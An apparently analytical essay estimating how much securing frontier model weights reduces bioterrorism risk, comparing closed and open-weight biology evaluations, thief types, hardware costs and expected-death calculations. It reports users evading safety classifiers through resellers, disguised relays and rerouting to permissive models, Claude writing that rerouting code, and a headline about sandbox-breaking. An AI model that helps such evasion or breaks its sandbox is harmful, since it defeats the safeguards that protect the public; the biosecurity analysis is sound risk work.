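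That sentence is compatible with the small ratios above, because Anthropic normally measures uplift against the tools of 2023, and a model can be far ahead of those while being only slightly ahead of a model that anyone can download. The company had also acknowledged in the Mythos Preview card that its definition of CB-2, read very literally, already covered many models, because they make expert teams more productive in general. It wanted the threshold to capture a step-change in what such teams can do. An open-weight model may well give significant help in the literal sense too. The statement about Mythos 5 is therefore strong evidence that the stolen model would be useful to a capable group, but much weaker evidence that it would be more useful than the group's alternatives.

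Anthropic again judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It released its newest model, Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes the main biological results from the newest model's card and agrees with Anthropic that the model does not reach CB-2, but complains that the company has not made clear what higher score would have changed its verdict.

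Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submitted reports without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier. Most participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic still finds "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as mistaking a small variation on existing work for a new idea. Mythos 5.2 was judged useful for known weapons but short of CB-2, and the same presumably applies to Opus 5.5, since it saved less time.

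The 15-day estimate measures how much work went into a report, and a longer report takes longer to reproduce even if its central idea would fail. It also doesn't show how long the same people would have needed with an open-weight model, which might have done much of the same reading and computing. The ratio between the two Claude models is 1.8 (15 divided by 8.4), larger than any of the ratios for plan quality. The newest models' lead may be growing faster in the amount of work they do than in the soundness of the result.

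The public version of Anthropic's newest model, Fable 5.2, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to the older Claude Opus 5. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, quotes Anthropic as saying that Opus 5 lacks "the same level of biological capability as Fable 5". Blocking legitimate researchers costs Anthropic business, so it presumably thinks the difference matters. Compared with an ordinary customer, who usually gets monitored access to Opus 5 for biology, a thief would gain a stronger model as well as freedom from monitoring.

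OpenAI and Google publish less evidence for this comparison. Both companies' models score well above expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting questions from the novice study. But neither these scores nor OpenAI's High rating shows that a closed model can do something an open-weight model can't.

### Tests that no longer separate the models

Developers often call a test saturated, which can mean either that models have passed the mark the developer set or that their scores have stopped rising. Anthropic described the Virology Capabilities Test as saturated in May 2025 because even its older Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts' average of 22%. But later models kept improving, and by April 2026 the best had still answered fewer than six in ten questions correctly. The table shows that test alongside two long virology tasks for AI agents and the errors in the biologists'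 protocols.

| Measure | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Mythos Preview (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Second long virology task | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Not stated | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Critical errors in protocols (out of 18) | 8.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 4.3 |

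Scores on the first long task barely changed in a year, while the number of critical errors in people's protocols roughly halved. An analyst who had only the first row would conclude that a model from May 2025 was as good as one from April 2026. Analysts could make the same mistake about open-weight models, because their developers mostly publish scores on short questions with known answers. An open model could match a closed one on every saturated test while its users' protocols still contained many more errors.

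Scores also depend on whether a test is multiple choice. Opus 4.5 scored 91% on ProtocolQA with multiple-choice questions, better than human experts. OpenAI asks the questions without answer choices, which someone in a laboratory wouldn't have either, and its GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8%, below the experts' 54%. The two scores come from different companies' models, but the gap is too large for that to be the only cause.

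The Mythos Preview card omits the biological evaluations that Opus 4.5 had already saturated, along with two others that Anthropic had replaced or no longer trusted. The remaining evaluations rely more on human graders and expert opinion, which are slower and more subjective. One older test that is not yet saturated measures whether a model can design DNA orders that are both usable and likely to pass suppliers' screening. No Claude model up to Mythos Preview could do this reliably, and Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6. This result matters for theft because suppliers' screening would still be in place after the weights were stolen.

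### Whether experts would gain more

One reading of the evidence is that open-weight models are close enough to the newest closed models that stolen weights would add little. Plans improve by perhaps a tenth to a third over half a year, the best plans hardly improve at all, and no model has yet helped anyone produce a feasible plan for a novel weapon. In a test of designing proteins that bind to a target, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 85.1% for that model and 82.6% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards, a ratio of only 1.03. Novices lose much of a model's help when they try to apply it in the lab, so such differences would probably disappear for them.

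On the second reading, there is a gap in long research tasks, catching errors and designing something new that doesn't show up on easy tests. The same Anthropic page reports results for a general test of scientific research by agents. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, compared with 52.6% for Fable 5.1, which came out ten weeks earlier. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 68.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 64.8%. Safeguards were on, and Fable 5.2 blocks fewer requests than Fable 5.1, so part of its lead may reflect fewer interruptions. But Fable 5.2 scored 1.4 times as high as Fable 5.1, a much larger ratio than any in the protein test. This fits the finding that open-weight models are furthest behind on long software tasks.

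Newer models also do better at design work. Anthropic had the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics grade its models on a task that Dyno had given to 57 skilled people since 2018. The task was to predict how well RNA sequences would work from a small set of measurements, then design better ones. The sequences were unpublished, so no model could have memorised them. Mythos Preview's average score beat three-quarters of the people on both parts, but not the best person on either. It did moderately better than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic describes Opus 4.5, which is about five months older than Mythos Preview, as notably worse. A lag of half a year could therefore matter more in design than in writing a known protocol. But the task took at most three hours, and Anthropic says its implications for longer work are unclear.

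Anthropic makes larger claims for later models. It says that Mythos 5, with only high-level human input, trained a model that outperformed a model 100 times larger recently published in *Science*. According to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), Mythos 5.2 developed a method for predicting the structure of the protein shells used in gene therapy, and the method accurately modelled 28 of 34. Both results suggest that a closed model could build better biological software than a group could download. Neither result comes with a score for an older or open-weight model on the same task, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

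Trained users are better placed than novices to exploit abilities like these, though earlier models seem to have given them little help with novel work. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) reports a small study in which graduate-trained biologists judged the consequences of a novel threat no more accurately with an earlier Claude model than with web search. By November 2025, an expert who probed Opus 4.5 for Anthropic found some of its ideas for enhanced threats credible, which had not been true of earlier models.

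The specialists who tested Mythos Preview were more cautious about its abilities. Anthropic asked more than a dozen of them to rate its help from 0 to 4. The median was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it 3, the equivalent of consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it 4, the score for rare insights from a world-leading expert. Several found that it helped most in the fields they knew least. One suspected that this was partly because people don't notice errors outside their own field. The model also tended to build on flawed ideas instead of challenging them, and sometimes proposed a complicated method that would fail instead of a simple one that would work. A trained team would catch more of these mistakes than a novice, but mainly in the areas where the team needed the least help.

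The person who gains most may be someone between a complete novice and a leading expert. *Five Things* (mattsbiodefense, 2026), a biosecurity newsletter, describes a small GovAI case study in which a non-expert used Anthropic's coding agent to adapt a biological design tool. The newsletter's author has long worried more about a clever person combining such tools than about someone with a chatbot and no biology. The study supports his concern about agents but is weaker evidence about theft, because it dates from April 2026 and, by the half-year estimate, open-weight agents should now be about as good as the one it used.

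The first reading seems right for novices and for known weapons, where an open-weight model already supplies most of the written help and the remaining errors are still enough to make an attempt fail. The second is more plausible for a funded team with trained biologists. Such a team would save time with a stolen Mythos 5.2, and its agents would probably make fewer mistakes on long computational work, but the tests don't show that it would succeed where it would otherwise have failed. That could change as soon as a closed model reaches CB-2, if no open-weight model has done so, because a stolen copy would replace a kind of expert the team could not recruit. Anthropic's growing hesitation since April suggests that its models are approaching CB-2, though the low feasibility scores in November suggest that they have not reached it.

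## Whether stolen weights would reach a non-state group and be usable

A stolen copy of Mythos 5.2 could save a funded team time only if the team obtained it and had the hardware and skill to run it. Unless the team stole the weights itself, the thief would need a reason to pass them on, and the weights would have to reach people who want a biological weapon. The chance that the weights are stolen and then misused is the chance of theft multiplied by the chance of each later step, given that the earlier ones have happened.

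Nearly all of these chances depend on who steals the weights. If a spy agency locks its copy away, the weights go no further, but an employee who posts them online makes them available to everyone at once. Delays matter too, because open-weight models keep improving while the copy changes hands. Suppose open-weight models trail the frontier by six months and someone steals a model on the day of its release. If the thief sells it after three months and the buyer needs another month to get it running, the buyer has two months before something about as good is free to download.

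### Who could take the weights

RAND (2024) consulted about 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and divided attacks on model weights into five classes by the attackers' resources. Each class has a matching security level that would probably stop most attacks of that class. The table's last column is inferred from each thief's likely motives and does not come from RAND.

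| Class | Who carries out such attacks | Matching level | What the thief would probably do with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs, or hackers who attack targets at random | SL1 | Publish it |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | SL2 | Sell it or demand a ransom |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, disgruntled employees, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist groups | SL3 | Sell it, demand a ransom, publish it or use it |
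| OC4 | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | SL4 | Keep it |
| OC5 | The most capable states in their few top-priority operations | SL5 | Keep it |

SL2 is mostly standard industry practice, applied without gaps. It does not cover threats from employees, which RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 addresses these threats by letting fewer people reach the weights and requiring them to use software that hinders copying. At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave the system. SL5 keeps the weights on an isolated network except when the model is serving customers, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for models at CB-2, which would aim to stop a state's ordinary operations but not its highest-priority ones.

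RAND also listed 38 attack methods and judged just eight to be feasible only for states. That count makes theft by criminals look easier than it is, because RAND's experts assumed the target had the basic security of an average technology company. But they rated the chance that a single operation would succeed, and the total risk is higher for a company that many groups attack.

The size of a frontier model helps defenders somewhat. Two terabytes of weights take about four and a half hours to copy out at a gigabit per second. At a hundredth of that speed, they take more than 18 days, which gives a security team much longer to notice. Criminals have moved such volumes out of less secure companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider.

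### Why a state would probably keep its copy

State intelligence services are the thieves best able to defeat good security, and they have the least reason to share what they take. A copy of the weights gives a government an advantage over its rivals only while few others have one. Selling or publishing it would alert the developer, who would close a route the spies might want to use again to steal the next model. A government that supplied a terrorist group would also risk retaliation if investigators traced the copy, and an outbreak could spread to its own population. States have given militias missiles and drones, but there is no public record of a state giving such a group a biological weapon.

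These reasons deter a government more than they deter the people who work for it. An official could sell a copy of the weights, or other hackers could steal one from an agency that guards it less carefully than the developer did. Hacking tools have leaked from state agencies before. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published software exploits from the U.S. National Security Agency, and a month later the WannaCry attack used one of them. WannaCry infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to RAND.

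A secret exploit can stay valuable for years because it works until its victims update their software, but a model's advantage over free alternatives fades within months, even if nobody knows that a thief has it. A group that stole the same weights two years after the first theft would probably gain nothing that it could not already download.

A government might also pass its copy to domestic AI companies. If one of them trained an open-weight model on the stolen model's answers, some of the stolen model's abilities would become available to everyone. Know-how could spread the same way, even if the weights were protected. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can convey some of the methods behind a model.

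A developer might never learn that a state had stolen its weights. RAND reports that most intrusions by the most persistent and capable groups, such as state actors, go undiscovered for years. The lack of a publicly confirmed theft is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened.

### How weights have leaked before

RAND counts one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, an anonymous user of the forum 4chan posted a link to a copy. A week after that, a programmer released software that ran the smaller versions on an ordinary laptop. In the second case, a compressed copy of a model from the French company Mistral appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive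 said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

The Mistral leak came from someone with legitimate access, and the LLaMA leak apparently did too, so they are poor evidence of how well a frontier company's own servers would resist an intruder. But they show how quickly a leaked copy becomes impossible to recall. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters and took up about 130 gigabytes, so a frontier model of several terabytes would spread more slowly. Once one person compressed it, though, others could share the smaller version.

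Criminals have a financial reason to publish stolen data. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates threaten to leak data unless the victim pays, and they put their terabyte of stolen data on a public website to increase the pressure. A gang with a stolen frontier model would more likely extort the developer than look for terrorist buyers, who are few and whose interest would attract the police. If the developer refused to pay, the gang might publish the weights, and a group could then download them without ever contacting the gang. An employee with a grievance or a strong belief in open access might publish the weights without asking for money.

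A published copy would also be easier to use than a private one. Volunteers would compress the model, remove its refusals and share software to run it. A private buyer would have to do this work alone or pay someone else. Publication is therefore the most likely way for a theft to help a terrorist group. It would also alert the developer and the authorities, who could ask suppliers to screen DNA orders more strictly.

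### The hardware needed to run a large model

Developers of closed models rarely disclose their size, so one to three trillion parameters is an assumption. Each parameter takes up two bytes at 16-bit precision, one byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. The weights of a one-trillion-parameter model therefore need 2 terabytes (TB) of memory at 16 bits:

1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 2 bytes = 2 TB

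The model also needs working memory, which grows with conversation length and the number of users. The table includes an extra fifth for this. Its figures are based on servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, and an illustrative round price of $3 per chip-hour. The last column gives the rent for eight hours a day over 30 days.

| Parameters | Precision | Weights | With working memory | Chips needed | Servers | Rent |
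|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 16 bits | 2 TB | 2.4 TB | 18 | 3 | About $17,000 |
| 1 trillion | 8 bits | 1 TB | 1.2 TB | 9 | 2 | About $12,000 |
| 1 trillion | 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 0.6 TB | 5 | 1 | About $6,000 |
| 3 trillion | 16 bits | 6 TB | 7.2 TB | 52 | 7 | About $40,000 |
| 3 trillion | 8 bits | 3 TB | 3.6 TB | 26 | 4 | About $23,000 |
| 3 trillion | 4 bits | 1.5 TB | 1.8 TB | 13 | 2 | About $12,000 |

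A funded group could afford any of these, and a lone novice might manage the cheapest for a few weeks. But buying the seven servers needed for the largest version would cost $2.1 million, at an assumed $300,000 each. Renting avoids that expense, but it leaves payment records and puts the stolen file on somebody else's machines. Anthropic describes a small group of freelancers in Russia, developing software for attack drones, who rented a machine with graphics processors to train their own model.

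Most of the cost of running a model comes from keeping all of it in memory, whether or not anyone is using it. RAND put the cost of computing a model's answers at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or under $7 per million words. A company gets close to that figure by serving many customers from the same machines. A small group pays more per word because it also pays for the time its machines sit idle.

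A patient group could use cheaper hardware. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so they can run from a server's ordinary memory, which is slower but much cheaper than GPU memory. The open-weight Kimi K2, for example, has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion at a time. At 4 bits per parameter, the server has to read 16 gigabytes for each token, so one that reads 400 gigabytes a second could produce at most 25 tokens a second. That is fast enough for questions and answers, but an agent that needs ten million tokens for a long project would take more than 11 days even at 10 tokens a second, and long projects are where closed models seem to have the biggest lead.

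Compression can also reduce what the thief gains. Rounding the weights to 4 bits usually reduces accuracy, though often only slightly. If the stolen model is only slightly better than the best open-weight model, even a small loss could remove much of that advantage. The open model may avoid this loss, because some developers prepare their models to run at about 4 bits, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

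A group that runs its own models would pay as much for hardware to run a stolen model as to run an open-weight model of the same size. A group without hardware could use an open-weight model more easily, because legitimate companies host the large ones and charge by the token, and they would not knowingly host a stolen model. The group would give up some secrecy, since a hosting company can inspect what its customers ask. A criminal could host the stolen model and sell access to it, much as resellers already do with Claude accounts, but customers would then have to trust the criminal with their questions.

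Running the model also takes skill. RAND says a thief needs the model's architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together, but might be able to infer it from the weights. Open-weight models come with this information and working software, while a thief would have to steal or recreate both. Coding agents, including open-weight ones, probably make the software work easier than it was in 2024. The group would also need biological skill, because people who can run a three-trillion-parameter model may not be able to keep cells alive.

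### Misuse through ordinary accounts

A group that wants a frontier model's help can open an account or buy access from a reseller without waiting for a theft. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* considers how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack, a much wider subject than the loss of weights.

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, the company does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

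In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research into changes that would help a virus spread and evade immunity. Such work can contribute to vaccines, but this project was planned for a military research institute. Anthropic's investigators found that requests of this kind normally came through a platform that sold access to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used a type of access that does not retain conversations. Its developer also set it up to send requests that Claude refused to another company's model.

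Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relays, and shared its findings with governments and other AI companies. The operator regained access within days. The developer then changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models instead of Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this change because the developer had described it as a fix for excessive refusals. The scientists also continued their work, and Claude helped edit their results.

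In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on a virus with pandemic potential. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked this work, so the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among Anthropic's weakest. Anthropic estimates that they gave mainly clerical help and much less than a stronger model would have. A stolen copy of a stronger model would have let the researcher get around the classifiers. But if open-weight models trail the frontier by half a year, those of May 2026 were probably already better than either model the researcher was using. The researcher used Claude anyway, so convenience may matter to such users as much as ability.

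The classifiers blocked little in the other three cases. One scientist, using a resold account, had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour. Two others used Claude for computational work on toxins, mostly described as drug research. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to stop novices from making known weapons, and it says the toxin work got through as intended. It now argues that only vetted users should get the strongest biological capabilities, because a classifier can't reliably infer an expert's intent from a technical question. For work that the classifiers allow, stolen weights would offer little advantage beyond secrecy.

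All the users in these cases were working scientists, several of them in state-backed programmes. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The disclosure is good evidence that skilled people will evade controls to use a closed model, but almost no evidence about terrorist groups, which Anthropic was not looking for.

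Rival developers can also use accounts to copy a model's abilities. Anthropic says that since February 2026 it has disrupted attempts by seven Chinese AI companies to train their models on Claude's answers. In its research, such training could pass on biological capabilities even when the answers contained little biology. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in presenting the practice as dangerous. If the finding is right, some of a closed model's biological ability becomes public whenever one of these companies releases the weights of a model trained this way. That would raise the risk from open-weight models and shorten their lag behind closed models, so a theft would add less.

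### What a local copy would hide

If the scientists behind the blocked grant application had used a local copy, Anthropic would not have found the platform through that request or been able to warn governments about the research. In one of the toxin cases, the researcher told Claude to keep the identities of the toxins and viral proteins vague in official progress reports. With a local copy, only the researcher would have seen that instruction.

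Two of Anthropic's cases outside biology show that a ban has little effect on a system that runs without Claude. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform that ran on local models for Mali's intelligence service. When Anthropic banned the account, the consultant lost Claude's help with development, but the platform kept working. In Yemen, a cell developing guided weapons had already built a simulation toolkit that worked offline, so it could continue part of its work without Claude.

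Monitoring is better at revealing misuse than at ending it. The grant case shows that a determined operator can return after a ban. A company can also monitor much less when it keeps no record of conversations. Still, a warning from Anthropic can lead a government to look at a laboratory it might otherwise have ignored. Anthropic could not give such a warning about anyone's use of a stolen copy.

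Open-weight models already let users avoid monitoring. A military researcher in China ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude while building software for electronic warfare, so some of the work could happen where Anthropic could not see it. Stolen weights would therefore hide additional activity only if their users would otherwise have stayed with a monitored service because open-weight models were not good enough. Few novices fit that description, but a trained and funded team might.

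## Calculating the biological harm that weight security averts

Better security averts biological deaths only when it stops a theft that would have led to a successful attack. The expected number of deaths averted is a product of six factors:

averted deaths = a × q × m × d × L × H

All the values in the table are invented, to show how the calculation works.

| Factor | Meaning | Invented value |
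|---|---|---|
| a | Fall in the chance that someone steals the weights | 0.1 |
| q | Chance that stolen weights reach a malicious group in time | 0.1 |
| m | Attempts a year by groups that have the stolen weights | 0.5 |
| d | Difference in the chance of success between the stolen model and the best open-weight one | 0.003 |
| L | Lag, in years, during which the copy gives an advantage | 1/3 |
| H | Deaths per successful attack | 1,000,000 |

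A value of 0.1 for *a* could mean that a security programme cuts the chance of theft from 15% to 5%. *q* covers every step from the thief's motives to the group's hardware. The 0.003 is the difference between 3% and 3.3% in the earlier invented example. The four months is a six-month lag minus the two months the group is assumed to need to get the copy and set it up.

With the stolen weights, groups make 0.5 attempts a year, each with a probability of success 0.003 higher than with an open-weight model. That adds 0.0015 expected successes a year. At a million deaths per success, this comes to 1,500 expected deaths a year, or 500 over four months. The programme has a 1% chance (0.1 × 0.1) of preventing a theft that would have reached such a group, so it averts 5 expected deaths.

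The five deaths averted are an expected value. The programme has about five chances in a million of preventing an attack that would kill a million people, and otherwise makes no difference to biological harm.

### When only the closed model has the ability

Suppose instead that the closed model has passed a threshold that no open-weight model has reached, so a stolen copy raises the chance of success by 5 percentage points (d = 0.05). With everything else unchanged, the programme averts about 83 expected deaths. If L is also a full year because open-weight models take longer to catch up, it averts 250.

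A difference of 5 points is hypothetical, but it is close to a published scenario. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the risk that a lone person or very small group causes an epidemic with an engineered virus. In one scenario, AI raises the share of science graduates who could make a known virus in a working laboratory from 1% to 11%. Righetti thinks that about a quarter of those able to make the virus would also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory, such as avoiding the police. A graduate's overall chance of success therefore rises by about 2.6 points, which would give 43 averted deaths. But Righetti's comparison is with a world that lacks such AI, so the full 2.6 points would apply to a theft only if open-weight models provided none of the help.

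The same caution applies to other methods that multiply these factors. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also estimates risk from the number of attempts through to the damage per success, but its baseline is an attacker who uses little or no AI. An analyst who took d from such a study would be including help that the group could have got from open-weight models.

The formula also assumes that a theft leaves the number of attempts unchanged. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar product of attempts, success and harm, but allows AI to raise any of the three. The assumption matters a great deal when d is small. Suppose the stolen model raises the chance of success from 3% to 3.3%, as before, and also raises the number of attempts from 0.5 to 0.6 a year. The extra successes rise from 0.0015 to 0.0048 a year, and the programme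 averts 16 deaths instead of 5. The additional attempts account for most of the extra successes, even though most of their chance of success comes from what was already public.

This effect is plausible because people may be more willing to try something that is more likely to work. In the scenario above, Righetti assumes that twice as many science graduates would try. It is less clear whether a theft would have this effect, since free models may already have encouraged the same people. A theft might encourage them further if news coverage convinced them that the stolen model was far more dangerous than anything they could download legally.

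### Which inputs move the result most

Doubling any one factor doubles the result, because the factors multiply, so the factors that matter most are those whose true values could be furthest from the invented ones. The next table changes one factor at a time, starting from the case with 5 averted deaths. The ranges for m and H come from Righetti's evidence, and the other ranges are rough judgements.

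| Factor | Low and high values | Averted deaths | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.01 to 0.3 | 0.5 to 15 | Expert opinion about security levels |
| q | 0.01 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 25 | A few leaks, and reasoning about motives |
| m | 0.07 to 2 | 0.7 to 20 | A short public record that may miss many cases |
| d | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 83 | Trials and tests that don't measure it directly |
| L | 1/12 to 1 | 1.3 to 15 | Several measurements, few of them in biology |
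| H | 20,000 to 2 million | 0.1 to 10 | Records of natural epidemics |

The difference in success, d, has the widest range of the factors and is the only one that could plausibly be zero. It is also the easiest to narrow, because researchers could run a trial comparing open and closed models, which nobody has yet done.

Righetti estimates that in about two cases in 30 years, a science graduate might have tried to cause an epidemic had it been feasible. That puts m at 0.07 attempts a year, much lower than the invented 0.5. But public records omit people who gave up and plots that the police stopped quietly. Some experts told Righetti that more than 30 times as many people intended to use one toxin as the official figure shows. If attempts to cause epidemics were undercounted by as much, m would be about two a year.

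These estimates cover the whole world, so they apply to a theft only if the thief publishes the weights. If a gang sells a single copy, only the buyer's attempts count. Publication raises both q and m, and treating them as independent will make the result too low.

Righetti considers the evidence on H relatively good because historians and epidemiologists have studied many natural pandemics. He estimates that an engineered epidemic would kill 2.5 million people, with a 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million, and that a released virus has a 20% chance of causing an epidemic. These estimates imply 500,000 expected deaths per release, half the invented value. Much of the average in the historical data comes from a small chance of a pandemic that kills more than 100 million people. When Righetti leaves out such extreme events, most of the averages fall from 1–4.5 million deaths to 400,000–1.1 million.

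A weapon that does not spread from person to person would usually kill far fewer people than one that does. Righetti cites a count of nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019. If H is anywhere near nine, the formula gives practically zero whatever the other inputs are. Nearly all the biological benefit of weight security therefore comes from preventing epidemics.

There is hardly any data for a. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, so nobody can calculate how often thefts happen, let alone how much a given measure reduces them. The evidence for q is little better, because we know only about the leaks that became public.

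The lag is the best-measured factor, but its value to an attacker depends on how long an attempt takes. The forecasts Righetti uses imply that, among science graduates, 63% of successes would come from people who work at it for at least a year, and 85% from those who work for at least six months. Most of these successful graduates would still be working when an open-weight model caught up, so if d were measured with the better model available throughout, it would be too high for a four-month lead.

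The programme averts 30,000 expected deaths if every factor takes its high value, and none if d is zero. Both extremes are possible, but the first is very unlikely because all six factors would have to be high together. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* proposes asking experts for a range for each factor and then simulating many combinations. This would be better than relying on one set of values, but the result would still depend on the experts' guesses. Anterola and colleagues used their method to calculate illustrative figures for cyberattacks but declined to do so for biology because they found the evidence too thin.

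### What security delays

A stolen copy gives a group a new ability early, but the advantage lasts only until an open-weight model has the same ability. Even perfect security can therefore delay the ability by at most the lag. In the worked cases with a four-month advantage, the programme delays the ability by an average of a × q × L, which is 1/300 of a year, or slightly more than a day.

Preventing theft delays a group less if it has several other ways to get the ability. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) assigns a yearly rate to each route, including theft, leaks, access through intermediaries and rival releases. If the routes are independent, the rates add up, and the average wait is one divided by their sum. In Commey's illustrative baseline, a sophisticated adversary has a total rate of 0.95 a year and waits an average of about 1.05 years for an adequate substitute. If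 theft accounts for 0.1 of that rate, eliminating it lengthens the average wait by about 45 days. With a total rate of 2 a year, eliminating the same risk of theft adds only about 10 days, because another route usually comes first.

A longer lag gives thieves more time to take the model while it is ahead, and the buyer more time to benefit from it. The case with 250 averted deaths includes only the buyer's extra time, because it keeps a at 0.1. If thieves are equally likely to succeed in any month, tripling the lag multiplies the benefit of security by nine, raising the number of averted deaths from 83 to 750.

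Commey mainly discusses whether developers should release weights, and he warns that withholding them can delay defenders more than well-resourced attackers. This objection applies less to preventing theft, because a developer can secure its weights and still give vaccine researchers access through its service. A stolen copy would rarely reach those researchers first.

The benefit of security recurs whenever a closed model passes another dangerous threshold, because a copy stolen earlier lacks the new ability and a thief would have to break in again. If that happened three times in five years, with d = 0.05 and L = 1/3 each time, security would avert 250 expected deaths, or 50 a year. The developer needs protection in place before a model crosses a threshold, because it may discover the crossing only after training.

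Some thefts would do more harm than the formula implies. If a thief publishes the weights, the lag for that model falls to zero for everyone who can run it. A rival company might instead use the stolen copy to train an open-weight model. This could shorten the lag for later abilities too, if the company learned methods it could reuse.

If a theft led open-weight models to catch up two months sooner at each of the next two thresholds, malicious groups would gain a total of four extra months with an important ability, the same advantage they get from the stolen copy itself. If one theft in ten had this effect and d was 0.05 at both thresholds, preventing a theft would avert another 83 expected deaths. But the shorter lag would also make guarding the next model less valuable, since a thief would gain less time.

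### Greenblatt's estimate for open release

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that openly releasing models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, "with a lot of uncertainty". He wrote the post after Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had this level of ability.

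Greenblatt's baseline is a world where nobody releases such models openly and the closed ones have strong safeguards. Most of the deaths in his estimate come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thinks open release would raise the chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 takes either an increase of about 0.33 points or some much deadlier pandemics. He does emphasise the small chance of extreme outcomes, and he adds that publicity about one attack could inspire others.

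Terrorists have long had easier ways to kill many people and have rarely used them. Greenblatt accepted in discussion that this lowers the risk substantially, but he found it hard to be confident that there would not be even a few slightly competent attempts, which he thinks is enough to support probabilities this low. A reader of the post calculated that epidemics and pandemics since 1900 killed the equivalent of 2.36 million people a year in today's population. Greenblatt's figure would add about 4% to that. When the reader asked whether anyone had modelled these deaths formally, Greenblatt replied that he knew of models based on expert surveys but that they were not yet public.

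Suppose a thief publishes the weights when no open-weight model significantly helps amateurs, and one catches up four months later. At his estimate of 100,000 deaths a year, those four months would mean about 33,000 deaths. With a = 0.1 and a 0.1 chance that a stolen copy becomes public, security averts about 333 expected deaths.

That condition probably no longer holds for a model like Opus 4, which came out in May 2025. Open-weight models that trail by half a year would have matched it by the end of 2025. If Greenblatt is right about the danger, most of it now comes from models that anyone can download, and guarding a closed model does not reduce that part. A stolen model that raised the death toll by another tenth would add 10,000 deaths a year, and by the same calculation, preventing its theft would avert about 33.

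Greenblatt does not conclude that people should campaign against open release at this level of ability. He thinks open models also help researchers reduce the risk of losing control of AI, which he considers the larger risk. A theft would bring less of that benefit, because most researchers could not lawfully use a stolen model.

### What forecasters expect

Righetti's model gives a lower figure than Greenblatt's. If AI could coach science graduates through both the laboratory work and the planning, expected deaths from lone attackers would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates were 2,000 without such AI and 8,000 with it. All these figures are medians of very wide distributions, and a decision about expected deaths should use the mean. If the distributions are lognormal, a common choice for quantities that range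 over several orders of magnitude, Righetti's ranges imply means about four times the medians.

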